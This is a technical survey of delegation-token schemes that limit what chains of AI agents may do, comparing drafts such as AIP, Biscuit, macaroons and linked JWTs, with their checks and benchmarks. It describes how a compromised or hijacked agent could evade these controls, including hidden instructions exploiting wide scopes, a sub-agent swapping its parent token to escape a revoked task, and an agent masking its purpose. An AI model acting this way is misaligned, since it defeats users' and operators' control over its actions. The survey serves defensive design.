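- **Standard:** a check can combine several conditions and test membership of a list, but rules cannot be recursive. A check might require, for example, that the delegating agent belongs to an internal domain.
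- **Advanced:** the full language is available, including recursive rules, with a cap of 1,000 iterations.

The Simple profile can give the sub-agent the search tool but cannot limit its searches to the contracts, because none of the templates covers a tool's arguments. That restriction needs the Standard profile.

The Advanced profile caps iterations because an attacker could write a token whose rules keep the enforcement point too busy to serve anyone else. The enforcement point should also limit time and memory, because even one iteration can be slow. For example, a rule that combines every item in three lists of 200 produces eight million combinations in one pass. Prakash recommends the Simple profile by default and requires software that does not support the Advanced profile to reject tokens that use it. The problem is less severe in Niyikiza's draft, but some regular expressions and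 CEL conditions are also slow to evaluate, and the draft recommends time limits for them.

Prakash tested 100 attempts to widen a child token's scope by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry, and both implementations rejected all of them. These limits are easy to compare, so the result is weak evidence of how either implementation would handle complicated rules.

### Seven dimensions in the Agent Passport System

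*Agent Passport System (APS)*, an individual Internet-Draft (Pidlisnyi, 2026), requires every delegation to set limits in seven dimensions, which cover more than tools and money. Omitting a limit makes the record invalid instead of leaving that dimension unlimited.

| Dimension | What it sets | Rule for the child |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Permitted actions, such as `commerce:checkout` | A parent's grant must cover each of the child's |
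| Spend | A limit per action and a cumulative limit | Neither may be higher, and the unit must match |
| Depth | How many further delegations may follow | At least one fewer |
| Time | Start and end | Within the parent's period |
| Reputation | A ceiling from 0 to 100 on the score the agent can use | No higher |
| Values | Named requirements for the agent | Keep them all, and perhaps add more |
| Reversibility | Tentative, compensable or irreversible actions | No closer to irreversible |

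A child delegation must stay within its parent's limits in every dimension, so one with half the money but an extra hour is invalid. Scope strings in APS may end in a wildcard, so `search:*` covers `search:contracts`. The strings have no natural place for a limit such as 20 results, so APS restricts the contents of a single call less precisely than Niyikiza's draft does.

The limits on reputation, values and reversibility use simple arithmetic, but they are only as reliable as judgements made outside the token, such as how to score an agent or whether an action can be undone. APS treats an unclassified action as irreversible, so an agent limited to compensable actions cannot take it. If a required reputation score is missing or out of date, the result is "indeterminate", which the caller must not treat as valid. Pidlisnyi states that the values rule only preserves the list of requirements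 and does not show that the agent complies with them.

### Five children and one budget

Suppose an agent with a ceiling of 100 cents starts five children and gives each a ceiling of 50. Each child's token passes, because 50 is less than 100. If every child spends its full amount, the total is 250 cents.

The subset rule doesn't detect this because it compares one child with one parent. That comparison is enough for tools, because if each child may use only tools that the parent may use, the children together have no tool that the parent lacks. But amounts of money add up across children, and an enforcement point that checks only one chain can't determine how many siblings the child has.

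AIP has this gap. Prakash defines its budgets, in whole cents, as ceilings for each token rather than running balances. At each call, the enforcement point checks that the stated budget is not negative, but it doesn't track what the agent has already spent, so even a single child could spend its 50 cents several times. An agent may record its actual costs afterwards, which helps an auditor but comes too late to stop the spending. Prakash leaves enforcing totals to the software that runs the agents.

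One remedy is for the parent to divide the budget, giving each of the five children a ceiling of 20 cents so that the total is 100. The children don't need to coordinate, but some of the money may go unspent. If one child needs 35 cents and the others need 5 each, the first runs out even though the whole job costs only 55. Someone still has to count what each child spends, and if a child can pay through several enforcement points, those points have to share the count. The scheme also relies on the parent to divide the budget honestly, because a compromised parent can sign five tokens for 50 cents each, and each token will look correct on its own.

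APS instead uses a shared counter, with a cumulative limit that applies to a delegation and everything below it. Before a payment, the enforcement point checks each delegation in the chain that has a limit. The money already spent, the money reserved for pending payments and the new amount must together stay within that limit. The enforcement point then reserves the new amount against all of these delegations in a single step, or against none. For example, if a parent has a limit of 100 cents and two of its children have each spent 50, the enforcement point refuses a third child's request for 1 cent, even though that child has room under its own limit.

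This works only if all the enforcement points use one ledger that puts their updates in a single order. Otherwise two of them could each approve spending the same last 50 cents. Because every paid call must reach this ledger, enforcement points can no longer approve spending offline. Zhou and Zhang point out that when a purchase times out, releasing the reserved money may allow a second purchase, while keeping it reserved may block useful work. A fixed identifier for each purchase lets the service recognise a retry, but an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order or switching to another shop, and the new request would have a new identifier.

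Dividing the budget is probably good enough for cheap, short tasks. A shared ledger makes sense when overspending would be worse than the delay and extra infrastructure.

### Who chooses the scope

Someone has to turn a request such as "prepare a briefing from our contracts" into a list of tools and limits. Users rarely know the tools' names, and developers don't know the task in advance. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes converting natural-language instructions into structured permissions that a person can review. Other researchers have tested whether a model can select the permissions itself.

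In *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching*, El Helou, Troiani and colleagues (2025) have the authorisation server decide whether a tool suits the user's task. A trusted proxy captures the user's request before the agent sees it, so the agent cannot misreport the task. When the agent asks for a tool, a model judges the tool's description against the task. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three tools from 12 public MCP servers. They then mixed correct tool requests with wrong ones, which were mostly for other tools on the same server. GPT-4o also judged the requests, with the following results on the test set.

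| Tools the task needs | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Precision is the share of granted tools that the task needed, and recall is the share of needed tools that the model granted. For three-tool tasks, the model refused 43% of the needed tools. One refusal can be enough to stop a task, and when El Helou and colleagues combined the decisions for each task, the false negative rate reached 0.78. This is close to the rate expected if the three decisions were independent, in which case about 81% of tasks (1 − 0.57³) would lose at least one tool.

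The model judged each tool separately, so a tool needed only for an intermediate step could easily look irrelevant. On another dataset, whose tasks mostly spell out each action, recall for three tools was 0.86. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a user's request will often leave the intermediate steps unstated.

CAPMAS (2026), by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, combines this kind of selection with macaroons, according to Zhou and Zhang. Macaroons stop a scope from growing as agents pass it on, but they can't correct a scope that was too wide from the start.

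*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the choice of permissions away from the model. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes allow each call and treats a scope that covers more tools as more sensitive. It then solves an optimisation problem to find the least sensitive set of scopes that covers the plan, and asks the user to approve any new ones. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack, proprietary models that chose the permissions themselves found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases, and open-source models did so in 20–34%. The same method found six real connectors with more permissions than they needed.

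MiniScope's guarantee covers only the plan it receives, and that plan comes from a model that hidden instructions may have influenced. Zhou and Zhang add that even a plan without that influence may be more intrusive than the task requires. If the agent plans to send all the contracts to an outside analysis service when it could read them locally, the optimiser will find the smallest set of permissions for sending them. MiniScope also can't stop extra calls inside a scope that the user has granted. User approval is a safeguard, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on the type of user. People who see that many prompts may stop reading them.

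There may be no single smallest scope. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines Google's published tables for 517 APIs, in which a method often accepts any one of several scopes. An application can fetch a file from Google Drive, for example, with either read-only access to all the user's files or read and write access to only the files it has created or the user has opened with it. Neither scope contains the other. MiniScope settles such cases with a cost formula, so its choice depends on what the formula counts as sensitive. A user with confidential files might choose differently from one who fears losing data.

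In a delegation chain, the orchestrator has to make these choices for each sub-agent. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training a model to do this. In one case, the orchestrator had to judge whether a reported land boundary change was justified, and it delegated the satellite images, the survey data and the legal definition to three sub-agents. The trained model gave each sub-agent fewer tools and a smaller part of the workspace than the untrained model did, and still completed the task. This single case doesn't establish how often the model chooses the right scope.

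When a scope is too narrow, the tool refuses a call and somebody notices, but when it is too wide, the task still succeeds and the extra permission goes unused until a hidden instruction gets the agent to use it. Developers who judge a scope by whether the agent finishes its work will therefore tend to widen scopes over time. To counter this, they would also have to test calls that the token should not allow.

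## How a delegation chain is built and checked

A well-chosen scope is of little use if the next agent in the chain can widen it. A holder should be able to add restrictions without contacting the issuer, but should not be able to remove existing ones. Macaroons and Biscuit do this by extending a single token, while UCAN and Niyikiza's draft link separate tokens.

### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a tag. The issuer computes the first tag with HMAC and a secret key K. Anyone who adds a caveat computes a new tag, using the previous tag as the HMAC key. In the briefing example, the tags might be:

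```
t0 = HMAC(K,  identifier)
t1 = HMAC(t0, "tool is search_index, limit at most 100")
t2 = HMAC(t1, "collection is contracts, limit at most 20")
```

The issuer gives the orchestrator t0. The orchestrator adds the first caveat and sends the research agent the identifier, the caveat and t1, but keeps t0 to itself. The research agent adds the second caveat and sends the sub-agent the identifier, both caveats and t2, but keeps t1 to itself. The sub-agent could use t2 as a key to add a third caveat, but it can't remove the second. To do that it would need t1, which it can't recover from t2 because HMAC can't be reversed.

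The enforcement point starts from K, recomputes all the tags and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then tests the call against every caveat, so nobody has to compare the caveats with each other. The same is true of Biscuit's checks.

As with any HMAC scheme, every enforcement point needs K to check macaroons, and could use it to make new ones. A basic macaroon is also a bearer token, and its tags don't show which agent added which caveat.

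*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, February 2026) proposed "delegation capability tokens" for AI agents. According to Prakash, these tokens build on macaroons, and the proposal included no protocol or implementation. Niyikiza cites the paper's argument that each delegation should explicitly transfer authority, responsibility and trust within a bounded scope.

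### Biscuit's signed blocks

Biscuit keeps the macaroon's structure but replaces the shared secret with signatures. The root issuer makes a one-time key pair, signs the first block together with the new public key, and puts the new private key at the end of the token. A holder who wants to add a restriction does the following:

1. Make another one-time key pair.
2. Sign the new block and the new public key with the private key from the end of the token.
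3. Replace that private key with the new one.

The recipient never receives the old private key, so it can't replace the last block with a different one. To check the chain, an enforcement point needs only the root issuer's public key. It uses that key to check the first block, finds the next public key there, and continues this way to the last block.

A Biscuit token includes the private key for its next block, so anyone who copies the token can use and extend it. A holder can prevent extension by sealing the token, which replaces the private key with a final signature, but anyone who copies a sealed token can still use it. Binding a token to one agent's key requires an additional mechanism.

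### AIP's three kinds of block

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses Biscuit for delegation chains and an ordinary JWT where only one agent is involved. The protocol also exists as an individual Internet-Draft, *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Prakash, 2026), which Prakash revised in August. Singla (2026) is an unrelated proposal with the same title.

The user or the user's software starts an AIP chain with an authority block, which sets the limits for the whole chain. Each delegation adds a block that identifies the two agents, narrows the limits and gives the reason for the delegation in words. When the work is finished, the last agent can add a completion block with a hash of its result and the cost. One token then records who authorised the job, which agents handled it and what they reported.

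The signature on a completion block shows who reported a cost of three cents, but not whether that figure is correct, so the block is only as reliable as the agent that writes it. AIP lets the delegating agent or an outside party add a signed confirmation, but does not require one.

The delegation blocks are also weaker evidence of which agent added them than they appear to be. Prakash says each agent signs its block with its own key, but an ordinary Biscuit block is signed with a one-time key in the token, which any holder of the token can use. Tying a block to a particular agent therefore takes an additional signature. For short-lived sub-agents in AIP, the orchestrator generates the key pair, so it knows the sub-agent's private key and either of them could have made a signature with it.

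### Separate tokens with links between them

User Controlled Authorization Networks (UCAN) is an open specification in which each delegation is a separate signed record. The record identifies its issuer and recipient by decentralised identifiers, from which a verifier can obtain their public keys. The recipient of one delegation must be the issuer of the next, so if the orchestrator delegates to the research agent, only the research agent can sign the record that follows.

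Niyikiza does much the same with JWTs, but identifies each agent directly by its public key. Every token contains its holder's public key, and the next token's signature must verify against that key. Each child token also contains a hash of its parent, computed over the exact bytes that the parent's issuer signed.

When Niyikiza presented the draft to the IETF's OAuth mailing list in June 2026, Neil asked why it did not use macaroons. Niyikiza answered that the enforcement point and the root issuer often belong to different organisations, so the enforcement point should need neither a shared secret nor a call back to the issuer.

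Neil also pointed out that the draft gives up an advantage of macaroons, since a sub-agent with a macaroon never receives the wider versions that came before. In Niyikiza's scheme it receives all of them, because the enforcement point needs the whole chain. Niyikiza replied that this was deliberate, because an orchestrator often makes several narrow tokens while continuing to use its own, and that the wider tokens are useless without their holders' private keys.

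That answer holds only while the keys stay secret. If the orchestrator's private key leaks, anyone who has received one of its chains, including through a tool or a log, already has the token to use with it. In a macaroon scheme, they would have only the narrowed token. The chain also reveals information because it isn't encrypted. If the orchestrator's token permits email to the user's address, the sub-agent discloses that address to the search tool with every query.

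### Three tokens for the briefing

The rest of the example follows the June 2026 version of Niyikiza's draft, which is valid until 17 December 2026. Two differences from the March version matter here. The March version used separate tokens for delegating and for calling tools, and required a new key whenever a chain switched between them. The June version drops this distinction, so the orchestrator can use one token both to email the user and to delegate searches. It also removes text patterns, regular expressions and CEL conditions from the core rules, which eliminates the faulty comparison of `/data/*` with `/data/reports/*`. Anyone can still propose constraints of these kinds as registered extensions with a comparison method shown to be sound.

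To get the first token, the orchestrator sends the company's login server its public key and a list of the tools it wants. The server should ask for proof that the orchestrator controls the matching private key, and may grant only some of the tools. After that, no agent needs the server. To make the sub-agent's token, the research agent puts in the sub-agent's public key, narrower limits and a hash of its own token, then signs the new token. With OAuth's existing token exchange, it would have to ask the server for each narrower token.

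| Field | Orchestrator's token | Research agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `jti` | `brief-0` | `brief-1` | `brief-2` |
| `iss` (signer) | `https://login.example.com` | Fingerprint of the orchestrator's key | Fingerprint of the research agent's key |
| `cnf` (holder) | Orchestrator's public key | Research agent's public key | Sub-agent's public key |
| Tools | Search and read files without argument limits; email the user | Search any collection, 1 to 100 results | Search the contracts, 1 to 20 results |
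| `iat`, `exp` | 09:58, 11:00 | 10:00, 10:30 | 10:02, 10:07 |
| `del_depth` | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `del_max_depth` | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| `par_hash` | None | Hash of `brief-0` | Hash of `brief-1` |

The identifiers are shortened; real ones would be long random strings. The research agent's token includes a wildcard for `collection` because the closed-world rule requires it.

### Checking the chain

At 10:04 the sub-agent asks for 20 contracts that mention "termination clauses". It sends the three tokens and a signed proof to the enforcement point. The list below summarizes the checks Niyikiza specifies. Steps 3 to 8 run once for each parent-child pair of tokens, so they run twice here.

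1. **Form:** the chain contains at least one token, nothing exceeds the size limits, and no identifier appears twice.
2. **Trust anchor:** the signature on the orchestrator's token matches a root key that the enforcement point already accepts. This token must also be unexpired, have depth 0 and contain no parent hash.
3. **Signature:** the child's signature matches the public key in its parent's `cnf` field. For the sub-agent's token, this is the research agent's key.
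4. **Signer:** the child's `iss` field contains the fingerprint of that same key.
5. **Depth:** the child's depth is one more than its parent's and within the maximum in both tokens. The maximum itself may fall along the chain but not rise.
6. **Times:** the child is unexpired and expires no later than its parent. Its issue time is no earlier than its parent's and at most 30 seconds ahead of the enforcement point's clock.
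7. **Scope:** the child permits only tools and argument values that its parent permits, according to the draft's comparison rules.
8. **Parent hash:** the enforcement point hashes the parent's signed bytes and gets the value in the child's `par_hash`.
9. **Requested call:** the last token permits this tool with these arguments. The sub-agent's token accepts any query, the contracts collection and a limit of 20.
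10. **Proof of possession:** the proof carries the sub-agent's signature, refers to `brief-2`, has a recent timestamp, and contains the same tool and arguments as the call.

If any step fails, the enforcement point refuses the call. It must check each token's signature before it interprets the contents, so that an outsider can't attack it with malformed data. The one exception is the identifier in step 1, which the software reads before the signature check and treats as untrusted. The ten steps need four signature checks and no network connection, but the enforcement point must keep a record of earlier proofs to refuse repeated requests.

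### Five broken chains

Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| What changes | Are all the signatures valid? | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| The research agent gives the sub-agent a limit of 200 results | Yes | Scope |
| The research agent sets the sub-agent's expiry to 10:45 | Yes | Times |
| A thief copies the research agent's token and signs a child of it, with the thief's own key as holder | No | Signature |
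| The sub-agent signs a fourth token for a helper | Yes | Depth |
| The sub-agent presents a different parent for its token | Yes | Parent hash |

The thief could write the research agent's fingerprint in the `iss` field, because the fingerprint is derived from a public key. That would satisfy step 4, but step 3 would still fail without the research agent's private key. The sub-agent can't get around the depth limit by putting false numbers in the helper's token either. A depth of 2 would fail because it isn't one more than the depth in the sub-agent's own token, and a maximum of 3 would fail because it exceeds the parent token's maximum.

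A swapped parent is the hardest of these to notice. Suppose the orchestrator has also asked the research agent to audit the company's suppliers, and has issued a second token to the same key for that task, with a limit of 500 results and an expiry of 11:00. At 10:03 the user cancels the briefing, and the orchestrator revokes the research agent's briefing token. This should also invalidate the sub-agent's token, whose parent is the briefing token.

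But if the sub-agent has a copy of the audit token, it can present that as the parent instead. The audit token also contains the research agent's key, so the signature on the sub-agent's token matches. The depth, times and scope fit too. Without the parent hash, the enforcement point would accept the chain as a valid one belonging to the audit, and the withdrawal would have no effect. With the parent hash, step 8 fails because the sub-agent's token contains the hash of `brief-1`, not the audit token's, and the sub-agent can't change that value without breaking the research agent's signature.

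The swap could also bypass a restriction. If the research agent had mistakenly given the sub-agent a limit of 200, the scope check would reject that limit under the briefing token, which allows 100, but accept it under the audit token, which allows 500.

In March, Niyikiza justified the hash mainly as protection against such weakened limits. The June version gives a better reason, which is that even if the scope still narrows correctly, a swapped parent changes which task the call belongs to, which approvals apply and which withdrawals affect it. The hash doesn't stop the research agent from signing a new child of the audit token at any time, because the agent holds both tokens.

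### What the signatures leave to the comparison

Four of the five broken chains have valid signatures throughout, so an enforcement point that checked only signatures would accept them. A signature shows that someone with the parent's key approved exactly these contents. An agent can sign a token that grants more permission than the agent itself has. The extra permission has no effect only because the enforcement point compares the child token with its parent.

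Descriptions of these schemes often blur the difference. In March, Niyikiza listed "cryptographically enforced attenuation" among the draft's goals. By June, Niyikiza had changed this to the more accurate "verifiable attenuation" and warned that an enforcement point with a faulty comparison provides no containment. Prakash still calls AIP's protection against wider scopes a cryptographic guarantee. Biscuit's signatures guarantee that the earlier blocks are present and unaltered, but the verifier must run the checks in those blocks to refuse a wider scope.

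The comparison matters even more in Niyikiza's scheme than in Biscuit, because the enforcement point tests the call only against the last token. This is safe if each token permits no more than the one before, because then the last token permits no more than the first. If any comparison is wrong, the last token may permit too much. Testing the call against all three tokens would guard against this with little extra work, and it would have caught the March version's mistake with `/data/*`.

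Checking that a scope is narrower doesn't establish that it is appropriate. A compromised research agent could limit the sub-agent to the wrong collection, and every check would pass. Niyikiza gives this as a reason to limit the depth of the chain, since each step adds another agent whose choices the enforcement point has to trust. If the limit is too low, however, a research agent that isn't allowed to make a narrower token for a helper may end up running the helper with its own token.

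### Asor's version of the algorithm

Several dozen individual Internet-Drafts now deal with some part of agent identity or delegation, according to one of them, the IETF's *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026). The Agent Delegation Chain is among the closest to Niyikiza's. Its September 2026 version, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), also links JWTs by a parent hash and states an intention to converge with Niyikiza's work. The two drafts use the same names for the depth and hash fields, but software written for one would misread chains written for the other.

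For example, Niyikiza's draft defines `del_max_depth` as the highest depth a token may have, so a value of 2 permits depths 0, 1 and 2. Asor defines it as the maximum length of the chain, so a value of 2 permits only two tokens, and the enforcement point would refuse the sub-agent.

Asor's depth check also uses only the maximum in the first token. Suppose that token allows a chain of three tokens, and the orchestrator lowers the maximum to two in the token it gives the research agent. The research agent should then be unable to delegate. But if it signed a third token with a maximum of two, that token would still pass the check, because the only other rule is that a child token may not raise the maximum. Niyikiza checks each child token against its parent's maximum, which enforces any lower limits that agents set later in the chain.

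A more serious gap is that Asor doesn't say which key each signature after the first must match. It requires a valid signature on every token, and the first token's signature must match a trusted root key. For later tokens, the obvious choice is the key of the parent token's holder, as in Niyikiza's step 3. But Asor's tokens contain only a fingerprint of the holder's key, so the software has to get the full key from somewhere else, and a programmer might take it from the child token itself.

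That would let in the thief from the table above. The thief copies the research agent's token, writes a child token with the correct parent hash, an equally wide scope and the fingerprint of a new key, and signs it with that key. The proof of possession succeeds because the thief controls the new key. Asor says that a captured token is unusable without its holder's private key, but the eight steps as written don't ensure this. Adding one sentence to the first step would fix the problem.

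Asor also checks each token against a cached list of revoked tokens, a step Niyikiza leaves out. The draft comes with an open-source implementation and a set of test chains that every implementation should accept or reject. The test cases include widened limits, swapped parents, excess depth and late expiry, so they are a good way to find disagreements between implementations. Asor's description of the set doesn't mention a child token signed by the wrong party, which would be worth adding.

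### How much the checks cost

Prakash measured AIP's chained tokens on an Apple M3 Max laptop, with 100 runs at each depth. The briefing example corresponds to the middle row.

| Delegations | Token size (Python) | Token size (Rust) | Time to check (Python) | Time to check (Rust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 444 bytes | 520 bytes | 0.110 ms | 0.188 ms |
| 2 | 1,172 bytes | 1,316 bytes | 0.248 ms | 0.403 ms |
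| 5 | 2,196 bytes | 2,448 bytes | 0.447 ms | 0.745 ms |

Each delegation adds about 340 bytes in Python and 380 in Rust, with the first adding slightly more. Rust is normally faster than Python but is slower here, which Prakash attributes to Rust's Biscuit library evaluating the rules more thoroughly. If so, the two columns of times don't measure quite the same work, but both stay below a millisecond at depth five.

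Linked JWTs take more space than a Biscuit chain because each JWT restates its whole scope, while a Biscuit block contains only what it adds. Niyikiza estimates that a typical token is 1 to 4 KB, so the three tokens in the example would total 3 to 12 KB. A Biscuit chain of the same depth takes 1.2 to 1.3 KB. The comparison is rough because the contents would differ.

The checks take little time compared with the language model. Prakash ran a workflow in which an orchestrator delegated to a specialist, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Over ten runs, the workflow took 2,749 ms on average, of which creating, extending and checking the tokens took 2.35 ms, or 0.086%. In a separate test with calls to an MCP server, a chained token added 0.18 ms to a call that took 0.30 ms without authentication.

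All of these tests ran on one machine, so the figures leave out network delays and heavy traffic. They also don't include a comparison with an OAuth server that issues a new token at each step, which Prakash lists as future work. That comparison would matter most to someone choosing a design. The measurements rule out one objection to offline chains, that checking several signatures and rules on every call would make agents noticeably slower.

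### What 600 rejected attacks show

Prakash also ran six kinds of attack 100 times each against AIP and against ordinary signed JWTs.

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Call the email tool with a token for search | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate again after reaching the maximum depth | Rejected | Accepted |
| Use a token 60 seconds after it expired | Rejected | Rejected |
| Use a token signed with an unrelated key | Rejected | Rejected |
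| Delegate without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
| Change one character of a token | Rejected | Rejected |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts, and ordinary JWTs rejected 400. A system with no signatures accepted everything.

These are conformance tests. Each attack breaks one explicit rule of the protocol, and the result shows that the software applies that rule. Running an attack 100 times adds little, because a correct program gives the same answer every time. The two attacks that only AIP stopped break rules that ordinary JWTs don't have. One of these rules, the ban on empty reasons, is also easy to satisfy, since an agent can hide its purpose by writing "research".

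An adaptive attacker would study the software and change tactics after each refusal. They might look for a rule that the Python and Rust versions handle differently, write a condition that is slow to evaluate, or misuse permitted tools without exceeding the token's scope. The simplest option, which none of the six attacks used, would be to copy a valid token and use it immediately. According to AIP's threat model, the token alone doesn't prevent this before the token expires, so AIP relies on encrypted connections and short lifetimes instead.

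## Who holds the key: decentralised identifiers and other agent identities

A valid chain shows which keys signed the tokens, but not who controls those keys. A verifier doesn't need to know that to check the signatures, because tokens like Niyikiza's already contain the keys. An identifier separate from the key is useful when an agent has to change its key without losing its name, or when a service wants to know which company runs an agent before dealing with it.

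### From an identifier to a key

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a line of text with three parts: the letters `did`, the name of a method, and a string whose meaning the method defines. The format is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, and *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) describes its newest version. A program called a resolver takes a DID, follows the method's rules and returns a DID document, which lists public keys and the purpose of each.

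The simplest method, `did:key`, puts the key in the identifier itself:

`did:key:z6MkmM42vxfqZQsv4ehtTjFFxQ4sQKS2w6WR7emozFAn5cxu`

The `z` indicates how to decode the rest of the identifier into 34 bytes. Two of the bytes identify the key type as an Ed25519 public key, and the other 32 are the key. The resolver builds the DID document from these bytes, so it needs no network connection.

With `did:web`, the document is a file on a website. The company in the briefing example could name its research agent `did:web:example.com:agents:research`. The resolver turns the colons after the domain into slashes and fetches `https://example.com/agents/research/did.json`. Apart from a line that identifies the format, the file might contain this:

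```
{
  "id": "did:web:example.com:agents:research",
  "authentication": [{
    "id": "did:web:example.com:agents:research#key-1",
    "type": "Multikey",
    "controller": "did:web:example.com:agents:research",
    "publicKeyMultibase": "z6MkmM42vxfqZQsv4ehtTjFFxQ4sQKS2w6WR7emozFAn5cxu"
  }]
}
```

The agent uses the key under `authentication` to prove that it controls the DID. If the key leaks, the company puts a new one in the file and the agent keeps the same DID. An agent with a `did:key` identifier would need a new identifier, and everyone who had issued a token or credential to the old one would have to reissue it.

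A third group of methods records keys on a distributed ledger, usually a blockchain, which many computers maintain together.

| | `did:key` | `did:web` | Ledger-based methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the key | Impossible without a new identifier | Edit the file | Send a signed update to the ledger |
| Availability | Works offline | Needs the website or a saved copy | Needs a ledger node, a gateway or a saved copy |
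| Cost | None | A domain name and hosting | Often a fee for each update |
| Whom the verifier trusts for the key | Nobody | The domain's owner, its host, the domain registrar and certificate authorities | The ledger's operators or its rules for agreement, and any gateway |

A ledger also keeps old records, so an auditor can look up which key an agent had last March. A `did:web` file shows only the current key unless someone saved earlier versions. But registering on a ledger takes time and money. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, registered agents on an Ethereum test network 100 times. The average registration took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 on the main network, at average prices for the year to November 2025. At that rate, a company that started a thousand sub-agents a day would pay $880 a day to register them, and each would spend about 15 seconds of its five-minute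 run waiting for registration.

Version 1.0 of the DID standard became final in July 2022 (W3C, 2022). Version 1.1 became a Candidate Recommendation, W3C's testing stage, on 5 March 2026. To leave that stage, it needs at least two working implementations of each feature, and a companion specification on resolution must pass its own tests. That specification reached the testing stage on 6 August, with comments open until 3 September, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026). Under the *Decentralized Identifier Working Group Charter* (W3C, 2024), the working group has until 28 October to finish both, less than two months after comments close.

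Neither version specifies individual methods, and software can conform to the standard while supporting only some of them. Two agents with standard DIDs may therefore be unable to look up each other's keys.

### AIP's case against DIDs

Prakash rejects DIDs for AIP partly because they "introduce blockchain dependencies", and criticises UCAN for inheriting the problem. Later, the paper says only that most DID methods depend on a blockchain. Sporny and colleagues write that many methods use a ledger but not all do, and the standard doesn't assume any particular technology. `did:key` and `did:web` need no ledger, and neither does the Agent Network Protocol, which keeps its agents' DIDs on ordinary web servers. A developer can therefore use DIDs without a blockchain, even if most methods depend on one.

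AIP's names closely resemble these two methods. A name such as `aip:web:jamjet.dev/agents/research` leads to a document on a website, while a name that starts with `aip:key:ed25519:` contains the key. Prakash recommends web names for long-lived agents and key names for sub-agents that an orchestrator starts for one task. The same division would work with DIDs. In the briefing example, the orchestrator could have a `did:web` name and the sub-agent a `did:key` name, needed only until 10:07.

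AIP's documents contain useful additions, including a maximum delegation depth and a start and end date for each key. If two keys' dates overlap, an organisation can introduce a new key while tokens signed with the old one still work.

Each document also carries a signature made with the agent's own key. Prakash argues that this would expose a forgery if an attacker took over the domain, because the attacker wouldn't have that key. But the verifier normally gets the key from the document itself, so the attacker could replace it with a new key and produce a matching signature. Only a verifier that had saved the agent's real key earlier would notice.

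Prakash's other objection to DIDs is stronger. An agent can prove that it controls a DID, but the verifier still needs an outside reason to trust whoever is behind it. The objection applies equally to `aip:key`.

### Linking an agent to its operator and user

Anyone can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to a bank's official agent. A `did:web` name shows that the agent's key is published on a particular domain, but the verifier still has to know that the domain belongs to the bank and not to someone who registered a similar name.

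Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements by one party about another, are meant to supply this missing link. W3C has a standard format for them. The company could sign one that gives the research agent's DID and names the company as its operator. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ownership, which identifies the person responsible for an agent, from delegation, which gives the agent limited authority for a limited time. The company's credential covers ownership. The root token links the user to the task, because the login server signed it after the user approved the briefing. The search tool may need to know the operator but not the user's name, and the login server can keep a private record of which user approved which token.

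In AgentDID, two agents check credentials as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random nonce.
2. The other agent returns its credentials and the nonce in a signed package called a presentation.
3. The verifier resolves the agent's DID, checks the signature with the key it finds there, and compares the nonce.
4. For each credential, the verifier checks the issuer's signature and the expiry, confirms that it trusts the issuer, and confirms that the credential describes this DID.

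Without the last comparison, an agent could present another agent's credential. Deciding which issuers to trust is harder. Before certifying an agent's origin, an AgentDID issuer confirms the controller through a trusted registry or a DID on a website with verified ownership. So even when the keys are on a blockchain, the link to a real organisation may depend on a domain name.

The same difficulty came up in a prototype from the Technical University of Berlin, which Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*. They leave open who should designate trustworthy issuers for agents. They suggest the European Union's eIDAS regulation as a possible model, under which authorities supervise such issuers and share lists of them. Those lists exist for people and companies and would need adapting for agents.

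### Vouchsafe and SPIFFE

Some systems don't use DIDs. *Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) presents a scheme for places without a working network, such as disaster zones. A Vouchsafe identifier is mathematically tied to a public key, and every signed statement includes that key, so a verifier can check the match by calculation. An agent can use four kinds of statement to attest to a fact, vouch for another statement within a stated scope, revoke one of its own earlier statements, or burn its identity, which cancels everything it has signed.

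As with `did:key`, a new key means a new identity. An owner whose key leaks can burn the old identity and ask others to vouch for a new one. A thief with the key could also burn the identity, but this does less harm than impersonation. The main weakness is that a revocation or burn affects only verifiers that have received it, and an agent has no reason to pass on bad news about itself. Kuri contrasts Vouchsafe with DIDs, which the paper says require external infrastructure, but this overlooks `did:key`.

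SPIFFE, a standard for identifying programs inside an organisation's own systems, bases identity on the running program instead of the key. A research agent's name might be `spiffe://example.com/research`. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains how SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, decides which programs get an identity. A SPIRE component on each machine checks details such as the account the requesting process runs under, the fingerprint of its container image (the packaged program) and the cloud provider's data about the machine. If these match what an administrator has registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token. Another process on the same machine can't get the research agent's identity just by requesting it.

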